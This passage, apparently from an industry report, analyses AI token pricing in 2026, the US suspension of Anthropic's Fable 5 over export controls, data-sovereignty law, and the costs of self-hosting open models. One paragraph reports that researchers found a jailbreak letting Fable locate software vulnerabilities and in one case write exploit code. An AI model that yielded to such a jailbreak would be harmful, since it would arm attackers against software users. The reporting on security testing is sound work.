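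A customer who never uses an open model can still benefit from one. The break-even rule for switching also gives the highest price per task at which a closed provider can keep a customer:

highest price = open cost + value lost to the weaker model + switching cost / number of tasks

Take the earlier example, in which a task costs $1.00 with a closed model and $0.30 with an open one, the open model's extra failures cost $0.20 per task, and switching costs $100,000. A customer with a million tasks would stay at any price up to

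$0.30 + $0.20 + $100,000 / 1,000,000 = $0.60

If the provider cuts its price from $1.00 to $0.60 and the customer stays, no measure of adoption or token share changes, but the provider loses 40 per cent of its income from that customer.

The limit depends heavily on the customer's size. It is $1.50 for a customer with 100,000 tasks, so the provider can keep charging $1.00 without risk, but it falls to $0.51 for a customer with ten million. The pressure is therefore greatest on prices for the largest customers, who supply most of providers' revenue. A provider can respond with private discounts, which lower the average price customers pay without changing list prices.

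Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, similarly argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge, even if they don't win market share. For the threat of switching to be credible, customers must have an open model that works for their tasks, a host they trust and engineers with time to make the change. The provider can also refuse to match the price, let its most price-sensitive customers go and keep a higher margin on the others. Or it can sell a cheaper model of its own alongside the expensive one, as OpenAI did with Luna.

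This kind of price pressure is difficult to prove because records don't show whether a customer got a lower price by threatening to use Kimi or a rival American model. The timing of the cuts, and which models became cheaper, can help to tell the two apart.

### What pushed prices down in 2026

According to Ramp, the average price that businesses paid for AI fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) pointed out that this undermined an assumption behind the industry's spending on data centres. Ramp's average for OpenAI and Anthropic together fell from $0.76 in the week ending 25 September to $0.56 four weeks later.

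These averages vary with the sample. 许 cites another index of what customers actually pay, compiled by the company Ornn, that stood at $0.83 for Anthropic and $0.45 for OpenAI. Ramp's averages in late October were $0.61 and $0.46. Ramp's token data come from businesses that use its tool for managing AI costs, and those businesses are more technical than its customers in general.

An effective price of this kind is total spending divided by total tokens. It falls when a provider cuts its list prices, but also when customers choose cheaper models or send more repeated text, which providers discount heavily. Suppose frontier models cost $1.50 per million tokens and standard ones $0.40. If the frontier share of tokens falls from 53 to 45 per cent, the average price drops about 9 per cent, from $0.98 to $0.90, even though no provider has cut its prices.

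Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September. That was still higher than at the start of July, so a move away from frontier models cannot explain a fall in price between the start of July and September. Customers may have moved to cheaper models within each group, and the providers had certainly cut prices.

There are several possible explanations for the price cuts. Ramp argues that open and Chinese models were not driving these trends, because so few businesses had adopted them. This is a reasonable argument about lost sales, but it does not rule out price pressure, which can occur without any adoption. Ramp's earlier reasoning also suggests otherwise. Its letter on the June data said there had been no broad price cuts because the American laboratories were not losing much business, but OpenAI made a very large cut soon afterwards.

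That cut, which covered GPT-5.6 Terra as well as Luna, came within days of Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights, as 许 reports. The timing fits a response to Chinese competition, though OpenAI could have planned the cut earlier. The choice of models is stronger evidence, because Luna and Terra are OpenAI's cheaper models and compete directly with DeepSeek and GLM. OpenAI later cut the price of Sol, which competes with Claude Opus, by only 20 per cent for input and a third for output. If OpenAI had been concerned mainly with Anthropic's best models, it would have had more reason to cut Sol deeply.

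The Databricks figures offer some further support. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by Tunguz in which open-weight models reached about 33 per cent of tokens in September, then levelled off at around 31 per cent as OpenAI made large price cuts. One would expect this if customers were choosing open models for their price and OpenAI's cuts reduced that advantage. But open models might have stopped growing for other reasons, such as running out of tasks that suited them.

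Competition among American companies explains other parts of the fall better. Luna and Terra compete with Anthropic's Sonnet as well as with Chinese models. OpenAI had also been behind Anthropic in business customers since the spring and wanted to catch up. In Databricks' programming tests, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed 89.1 per cent of tasks, but Opus cost about 32 times as much per task. The open models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 did slightly better, at 93.1 per cent, but a customer could threaten to leave Anthropic by citing Luna alone.

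SpaceX's AI business has become a third American competitor, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 per cent, and Kharazian expects it to push the other two companies' prices down further. Kharazian's October letter, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), also attributes the pressure on spending to specialised models that use fewer tokens.

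Open models therefore probably strongly influenced OpenAI's July cuts to the prices of its cheaper models, but had much less effect on the price of frontier models. How much of the 41 per cent came from each cause is unknown. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token rose by almost 20 per cent in May and was flat in June, so at least there, the fall began only around the time K3 and the price cuts arrived.

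### What the price cuts did to revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew despite cheaper tokens. On 26 October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) takes quarterly figures from an amended version filed shortly afterwards. Revenue was $4.72 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third.

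Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47 per cent higher than the quarter before, but the increase was $5.40 billion, down from $6.84 billion in the second quarter. Most of the slowdown seems to have come after July. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, but SaaStr calculates that it grew by only 3 to 4 per cent a month in August and September.

Price cuts may have reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to the financial site ZeroHedge's reading of the filing, which SaaStr cites. Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion in revenue to match the second quarter's increase. The cuts would account for about two-fifths of that shortfall, or less if lower prices increased use. The rest could include work that customers moved to OpenAI or open models, and work they decided not to do.

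Ramp's figures for its top 1 per cent of spenders also seem to show a peak in July followed by a fall. They call for caution because the revisions to the July figure are larger than the fall. Ramp first put July spending at $7,400 per employee, then raised it to about $8,000, and the figure was $9,873 by the time SaaStr used it. In October the same group spent about $10,200 per employee, a new high.

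Single weeks are even less reliable. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic had 60.5 per cent of token spending in Ramp's sample, up from 51.3 per cent four weeks earlier, while OpenAI's share fell from 44.2 to 35.1 per cent. Total spending rose by 8.9 per cent, so on these figures Anthropic's income from these businesses would have risen by 28 per cent and OpenAI's would have fallen by 14 per cent. For October as a whole, however, Kharazian reports growth of 0.5 per cent for Anthropic and 2.1 per cent for OpenAI.

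Volume has kept growing faster than spending. Ramp's sample used 37.1 per cent more tokens in that October week than four weeks before. 许 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, and that demand for the most profitable frontier models had grown half as fast. If that estimate is right, much of the providers' added volume comes from work that earns them less per token.

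Anthropic could withstand some pressure on its prices. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion and its cash at $131 billion. But that half-year ended before the July price cuts, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. It needs revenue to keep growing for years, so losing new work to cheaper models could hurt it even if it keeps all its current customers.

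Much of the new work may suit cheaper models. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer high. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects such work to go to fast, inexpensive models, which could be closed American models or open ones like those Airbnb uses.

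Anthropic's filing warns investors that "any adverse change in demand from our largest customers" could harm its business. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing also warns, among its China-related risks, that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and expand faster.

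## The Fable 5 suspension: dependence on American providers and control of data

American regulation interrupted Anthropic's sales months before the company filed that warning. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The episode gave companies a reason other than price to consider open-weight models, because a company that holds the weights can keep running a model after a government orders the supplier to stop.

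### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that let them use Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

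On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received the directive at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, without details of the security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models that night but kept all its others available, including Claude Opus 4.8.

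Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It reported that in its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit, though it had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is correct, the order stopped foreign customers from using Fable for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable returned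 to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds had to wait for those services to restore it.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. To comply, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of each user, including its own employees, not just block foreign internet addresses. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

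Checking who is using a model is especially hard when a company reaches it through an API. A request identifies the account that pays for it, but a bank's internal tool may pass on questions from staff of many nationalities, or from software working on their behalf. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for such indirect connections and for systems that adopt the latest model automatically. American companies lost access along with everyone else, even though their provider was also American.

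Buying the model from a European data centre did not help either. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had offered Fable in its Stockholm region from the first day. On 12 June, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as Dey, Dastin and Thomas reported for Reuters.

The suspension probably did little practical damage, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt important work around it in that time, and those that had could fall back on Opus 4.8, which scored nearly as well on the Artificial Analysis index. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals had been piloting the model, but a pilot doesn't mean they relied on it. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more harm.

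### What politicians said and what customers did

European politicians from very different parties, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for more independence from American AI (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The European Commission's response was milder. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that measures such as the US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026).

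Many described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington had used against Europe. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published a counter-argument that the government wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available, so the effect on foreigners was a by-product. The government's motive matters for predicting when this will happen again, but a customer who needs a model to stay available risks losing access either way.

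On 3 June the European Commission had already proposed laws meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package with an estimated €422 billion of investment. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, according to the same article, so American providers could still compete for the rest.

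There is much less evidence that customers moved. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, said that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* repeats his claim from The Verge without naming companies or giving numbers. The same article reports that France cited the suspension when it decided to replace the American company Palantir, but Palantir supplies data-analysis software, so the decision took no work from Claude. In early July, Fortune (2026) found that many more American enterprises were talking about open models.

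Ramp's payment records show that the share of AI-buying businesses that paid a model-serving platform did not jump after the suspension. It rose in July and August at about the same pace as in the first half of the year. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly until the end of July. Neither record rules out a shift among customers abroad, since Ramp covers only American businesses and Anthropic's total could hide losses in Europe. Backup contracts might not show up in either record, because a company pays little for a model it keeps in reserve.

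### Four meanings of sovereignty

"Sovereign AI" can mean several things, and a product that provides one of them may not provide the others. Marc Warner, a co-founder of the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that sovereignty is "a continuum" and that a country can control key points without controlling everything. When a company is choosing a model, it helps to consider separately where its data is located, which governments can demand the data, who can withdraw the model and where the next version will come from.

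Location means the country where machines process and store a company's requests. Many contracts and regulators address this first, and providers find it the easiest to promise. Compelled disclosure depends more on who holds the data than on where it is, because a government can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data stored in another country. The problem in June 2026 was withdrawal, and the location of the machines made no difference. The supply of new versions matters over a longer period, because a company can keep a model for years but its competitors will have better ones.

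| Arrangement | Where the data is processed | Which government can compel disclosure | Who can withdraw access | Who supplies the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's API | Often the United States, unless the contract specifies a region | The United States | The provider or the US government | The American provider, if US rules allow it |
| American provider's European service | Europe, apart from any copies the provider keeps elsewhere | The United States and the European country | The provider or the US government | The American provider, if US rules allow it |
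| Chinese developer's API | China, in DeepSeek's case | China | The developer or the Chinese government | The Chinese developer |
| Chinese weights on the company's own hardware | The company's premises | Any government with jurisdiction over the company | Nobody can switch off the copy, though the company's own government could forbid its use | The Chinese developer, if it keeps publishing weights |

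Renting from a host falls between the last arrangement and the others. A French host running Kimi would keep the data and the service under French control. An American host would expose the data to the risk of American disclosure orders again, but the customer could move the same model elsewhere if that host had to stop offering it.

### The law on disclosure and transfers

The main American law on data held abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It arose from a dispute in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland. Congress settled the matter by requiring communications and cloud providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A company that hosts a model and keeps customers' prompts would probably fall under this rule, even if it stored the prompts in Stockholm.

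Investigators still need a legal order to obtain data under the Act, normally a warrant from a judge for the content of communications. A provider can ask the court to cancel a demand about a foreigner abroad if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. The Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data when it has no key, so customers gain real protection for stored records if they alone hold the keys. Encryption helps less while a model is working, because the machine has to read the text to answer.

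China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a broader and vaguer duty. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. The law does not require a court to approve these requests. Lawyers disagree about how far the articles reach outside China, but this matters little for DeepSeek's API, because the company stores its users' data in China. When a company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, DeepSeek receives no prompts that it could hand over.

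For personal data, European companies must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its transfer rules apply only when personal data leaves the European Economic Area or when someone outside can view it. The company then needs one of several legal grounds:

- The Commission may have decided that the destination protects data adequately. It did so in 2023 for American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, but it has made no such decision for China.
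- The company and the recipient can sign the EU's standard contractual clauses. The company must then assess whether the law of the destination would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises.
- In limited cases, the company can rely on an exception such as explicit consent.

The assessment is the hard part of using a Chinese API. In May 2025 the Irish data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European data was adequately protected when its staff in China viewed it remotely. A business sending customer records to DeepSeek would also have to show that the data was adequately protected under Chinese law.

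Downloading weights from China involves no transfer of personal data out of Europe, so a company that runs them locally avoids these rules. It still has to meet the rest of the GDPR, including the duties to secure the data and have a lawful reason for using it. An American provider's European service can also avoid a transfer in ordinary use. But an American court order could create conflicting legal duties for the provider, because Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign order by itself as grounds for sending data abroad.

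### Fable 5's data-retention terms

Some customers had objected to Fable before the government intervened. Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated contracts under which it stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that using Fable overrode such agreements for that traffic. A business sending 10,000 requests a day would have about 300,000 on file at any time, all of which a hacker might steal or a court might demand.

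The change was greater for customers of Amazon's model service, Bedrock. With earlier Claude models, prompts had stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ (2026) notes that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews. To use Fable, customers had to agree to send their data to Anthropic, where people might review it. A bank running Fable in Stockholm could therefore still have its prompts leave AWS's systems. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable the day after launch while its lawyers studied the terms, according to a report in The Verge that Reuters summarised.

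Anthropic said it needed to keep records of requests because some misuse is visible only across many of them. An attacker can split a job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, so a system that checks each request and then deletes it may find nothing wrong. The company also wanted the records to study jailbreaks, and said it would not train models on them. These arguments are reasonable, but a hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality may still be unable to allow its requests to be kept.

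In September Anthropic largely gave way on data retention. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 companies and public bodies. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks for signs of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose the month before, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Competition between American providers may therefore have mattered as much as the threat from open models.

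The new terms had not reached everyone by late November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5 and its successors. Eligible customers can have their data deleted immediately, but only for internal business use and for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw this option. Anthropic probably lost some sales because of its retention terms. Mowshowitz lists them among the reasons for its weaker third quarter, along with customers' dislike of recent Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

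### Regional processing and sovereign clouds

American providers have answered European concerns mainly with promises about where data goes. At Fable's launch, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* offered customers in Stockholm processing within that region. Customers in Frankfurt, Paris and several other European locations could choose routing within a group of European regions. From Fable 5.1 on, AWS also kept the retained records inside its own systems and did not have to share them with Anthropic. Together these measures reversed most of the changes the June terms had made to data location.

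Sovereign clouds are also meant to deal with disclosure. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with a separate German company and staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so it remains unclear who controls the data under the CLOUD Act. Testimony from Microsoft suggests that this is hard to settle by contract. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

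France has gone further by having domestic companies run American technology. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. An American court would find it harder to enforce an order against S3NS or Bleu. However, both depend on updates from the United States, which an export order could stop.

None of this would have kept Fable running. The order applied to the model, so Anthropic would have had to withdraw it from a sovereign cloud just as it did from Stockholm. A closed provider could prevent such a shutdown only by giving the customer a copy that works without the provider's permission, which would mean giving up the control that makes the model closed.

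### Whether the suspension is a reason to choose Chinese weights

Some commentators treated the unreliability of American access as a reason to use Chinese models. *The Day a Coding Model Got Banned, and Your Roadmap Got Riskier*, a newsletter from the consultancy ZURB, calls China "the easy button" because companies can download its models and no one in Washington can turn them off. The same is true of any model whose weights a company already holds, including American ones. If a company runs the model on its own hardware, the entries in the first three columns of the table are the same whether the weights came from Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon, and only the source of the next version differs.

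The simplest protection is to use several closed providers. That would have been enough in June, when a company without Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, was weaker than Opus, so a customer who switched to it would have given up more quality than necessary.

But several American providers can lose access to their foreign customers at the same time. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an order that covers all American providers, and *i* the chance of an interruption that affects only one of them. A company with two American providers loses both with a probability of

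*c* + (1 − *c*) × *i*²

If the separate risk of losing each provider and the common risk of losing all American providers are both 1 per cent, a company with one provider has about a 2 per cent chance of losing it. A company with two has a 1.01 per cent chance of losing both, and a company with three still has a chance just above 1 per cent of losing all of them. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any small values. Extra American providers remove most of the separate risk but leave the common one. Only a supplier outside American control or a copy of the weights reduces the common risk.

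European models would remove the dependence on American providers and also keep the next version under European control. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called for European open-weight models in a statement that his political group, Renew Europe (2026), published after the order. Mistral is the main candidate, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned about such a cut-off for two years, according to The Next Web. But its models were well behind the American ones in June. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe would do better to build smaller, more efficient models than to race for the last few percentage points. For routine work such as summarising support calls, a company may already be able to use a smaller model.

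American open-weight models are a stronger alternative now than they were during the suspension. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, is not far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. US export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published, and the US government could not recall copies that companies abroad have downloaded. It could still discourage future releases. Chinese developers could also stop publishing, for commercial reasons or on Beijing's orders, so buyers cannot rely on either country to keep releasing open-weight models.

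Chinese weights therefore make most sense for a company that needs performance close to that of the best open models, has to keep working if all American services stop, and can run a large model itself. It must also accept the risk that its own government will restrict Chinese models. Other companies can get most of the protection from an American or European model that they have tested in advance.

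The value of a backup depends on how much harm an interruption would do. A company that would lose $20,000 a day would lose $380,000 in a nineteen-day suspension. If it expects one such suspension in a hundred years, a perfect backup is worth $3,800 a year, barely enough to pay an engineer to test it. A hospital that relied on a model to treat patients would value a backup far more.

A backup model kept in reserve takes almost no revenue from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it makes it easier for customers to leave later. In the earlier break-even example, switching cost $100,000 and paid off after 200,000 tasks. If the company has already spent $80,000 of that on testing and approving an open model as a backup, a full switch pays off after only 40,000 tasks.

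## Running a foreign model on a company's own hardware

An open-weight backup is safe from every outside supplier only if the company also controls the machines it runs on. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the worst way to lose a task is to a model on the customer's own hardware, because they earn nothing from that model, while a customer that routes work between models usually still buys something from them.

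### Who does it

The clearest case followed a security breach at Hugging Face, the American company that runs the leading public collection of open models. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Thomas (2026) describes the investigation in *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation*. Staff first tried to analyse a log of 17,000 events with frontier models through commercial APIs. The log contained working attack code and stolen credentials, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, so the credentials never left its systems.

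American providers lost that job because of their own restrictions, and a lower price would not have won it back. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model available that week, and its Chinese origin probably mattered little.

Public bodies provide smaller examples. The University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons, in Switzerland, serves Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to about 15 students at a time from its own server, according to its *LLM Inferenz Server*. Students use the model through a chat page or a program that edits files and runs code. In Bavaria, the research institute fortiss set up a project to host DeepSeek and Llama on its own machines, so that small firms could see what a model can do without sending their data to an outside provider. These are a teaching service and a demonstration, so neither shows that a business would depend on such a system.

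Siemens, the German engineering company, often appears in lists of Western companies that use Chinese AI. In March 2026 its chief executive, Roland Busch, said its developers preferred Chinese open models to closed American ones for some tasks in training industrial AI because the tokens were cheaper and the parameters could be customised (Chen, *Siemens CEO says customers holding back on investments due to Iran war*, Reuters). Startmag's *Why DoorDash, Siemens, and Airbnb Choose Chinese AI*, which summarises the Financial Times, names DeepSeek and Z.ai as suppliers alongside Nvidia, Mistral and American laboratories. Neither article establishes where Siemens runs the Chinese models, but Busch's remark about token costs suggests that the company pays a host for at least some of them.

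Siemens has wanted its own machines for some time. *Siemens Internal LLM APIs* (Yang, 2024), a presentation from May 2024, described a service that gave the company's developers open models while keeping all data inside Siemens. The service ran on servers rented from Amazon. The team listed on-premise hardware as future work and estimated that a machine of its own would pay for itself in three to four months compared with renting. The presentation predates the Chinese models Siemens uses now.

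Siemens lets buyers of its chip-design software run the AI functions entirely in their own data centres, using Llama Nemotron models from the US company Nvidia, according to AI Magazine (2026). Siemens has also said that it is exploring Qwen for its product-design software under a partnership with Alibaba. Its chief executive, Busch, mostly uses Claude Code and Gemini, in versions that protect company data, he told the German news agency dpa in an interview published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *KI und Zukunft der Industrie*. He nevertheless expects a market correction if Chinese models stay cheaper, according to Dobler (2026), in *Laut Siemens-Chef Busch könnte billige KI aus China US-Konzerne im Wert drücken*. These reports are good evidence that a large manufacturer mixes suppliers, but not that it has moved Chinese models onto its own hardware.

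There is even less evidence about banks. *DeepSeek success spurs banks to consider do-it-yourself AI*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that some banks were again considering building their own models because these would be easier to control. Two banks that have since described their open models chose American ones. *Models for nothing* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that Australia's CommBank used OpenAI's Whisper and Google's Gemma to catalogue 12,000 hours of video. The job cost about $1.31 per hour of video, or less than $16,000 in total, and would have taken the bank's five archivists at least a year. Meta is building smaller models for Britain's NatWest on an open base. Either bank may be running its models on rented machines rather than its own hardware.

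The usage and payment records do not show what share of companies run models on their own hardware. OpenRouter and Vercel count only requests that pass through their own services, and Ramp would see a company's payment for a server but not which model it runs. Sataua notes that few companies have disclosed using Chinese models at all. Organisations that keep a model in-house for secrecy have little reason to advertise it, so there may be many more cases than the public ones.

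### Why regulated companies consider it

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It treats dependence on outside technology suppliers as a risk that each firm has to manage. When a service supports an important function, the firm has duties that are awkward to meet with a closed model:

- **Concentration.** Before signing a contract, the firm must assess how easily it could replace the supplier and how much it already depends on that supplier for other services.
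- **Exit.** It needs a tested plan for leaving without disrupting its business, for example if the supplier fails or the service gets worse.
- **Audit.** The contract must allow the firm and its supervisor to inspect the supplier.

A bank that stops buying Claude loses access to the model, but a bank that holds a model's weights can change hosts or bring the model in-house and keep the system it has already tested. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Moonshot or Z.ai would probably not count as a supplier if it provided only a file to download and no continuing service. The bank would then have no AI provider to audit, but DORA could still cover the companies that supply and maintain its servers. The bank would also have to test its own systems and report serious incidents.

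Dubach (2026) argues in *Put the Model in the Basement* that banks must also prepare for critical foreign providers to change their rules. Anthropic's customers faced such a change in June 2026, when Fable 5 came with compulsory data retention. But DORA does not require anyone to own servers. A bank can also meet DORA's exit rules if it has contracts with two API providers and a tested way to switch between them. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that banks have raced to build systems that let them replace Claude with an open-weight model.

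Isolated networks are a stronger reason to run a model locally. Some factories, laboratories and defence sites keep their most sensitive computers on networks with no internet connection, so those computers can't reach a provider's API. A downloaded model needs no account or outside connection, and staff can bring in a new version on a disk.

For a company that cares mainly about where its data goes, using a host in its own country is easier than running a model on its own hardware. T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, runs GLM 5.4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 in Germany, alongside open models from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Mistral. Gosign offers GLM 5.3 on machines in Germany for €1.625 per million tokens, with no American company in the chain of contracts (*GLM*, 2026).

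### How much memory a model needs

A server has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory, plus working memory for the requests it is handling:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 GB at one byte each. Holding them requires at least ten 80 GB chips, which would leave only 47 GB for everything else. Since manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, a buyer would need two servers, or one whose chips have more memory. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of computation. It doesn't reduce the memory required, because the next token may use different parameters.

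Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. Thomas describes one byte per parameter as nearly lossless and half a byte as the practical minimum for business use. The table's figures cover only the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | 80 GB chips | Memory at half a byte each | 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
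| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 20 | 800 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 10 | 377 GB | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 284 GB | 4 | 142 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 | 61 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula's estimate because developers keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 TB, so its weights would fill 20 of these chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 because a cluster also needs working memory for many users and enough speed to answer them.

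Most of the working memory goes to intermediate results that the model stores for every token of each conversation. In a common design, the number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model stores the keys and values that each layer's key-value heads compute for every token in a conversation. A model with 64 layers, eight such heads per layer, 128 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number needs 262,144 bytes per token. A 32,000-token conversation then takes 8.4 GB of memory, and ten at once take 84 GB, which can exceed the size of a small model's weights. Many recent large models use designs that reduce this memory use.

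The larger of the two Qwen models on the Swiss university's server takes up about 125 GB at one byte per parameter. FHGR lists the server's four chips at 46 GB each, or 184 GB in total, which leaves about 59 GB for the students' conversations.

A small model can run on a gaming card. Langer (2026), in *Downloadable Doesn't Mean Deployable*, reports that Qwen3.6-27B runs on one Nvidia RTX 4090 and scores 77.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test. The card has 24 GB of memory, so the model fits when compressed to half a byte per parameter, but not at one byte. As Thomas warns, published scores almost always come from the full-precision model, so a company should test the compressed version on its own work before relying on that figure.

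### What a token costs on owned hardware

Consider a company that runs GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter on a server with eight chips of 141 GB each. It keeps a second server as a spare. The costs below are assumptions, and actual quotes will differ:

- two servers at $300,000 each, spread over 36 months, cost $16,700 a month
- 20 kilowatts of power at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour costs $2,200 a month
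- one full-time engineer costs $15,000 a month

The total is about $34,000. Suppose the working server can read 10,000 tokens and write 1,000 tokens every second, which comes to about 28,900 million tokens in a month of continuous use. The cost per million tokens is then

$34,000 / (28,900 × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of that capacity the company uses. At 10 per cent utilisation, a million tokens costs $11.76. At 70 per cent it costs $1.68. A server that is busy only in office hours cannot get far. Eight hours a day for 22 days is 176 of the 730 hours in a month, so even at full load throughout those hours, utilisation is 24 per cent and the cost is $4.90.

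The next table compares this with what a company could buy instead, assuming ten input tokens per output token and no discount for repeated text.

| Alternative | Price per million tokens | Monthly tokens at which owning breaks even | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
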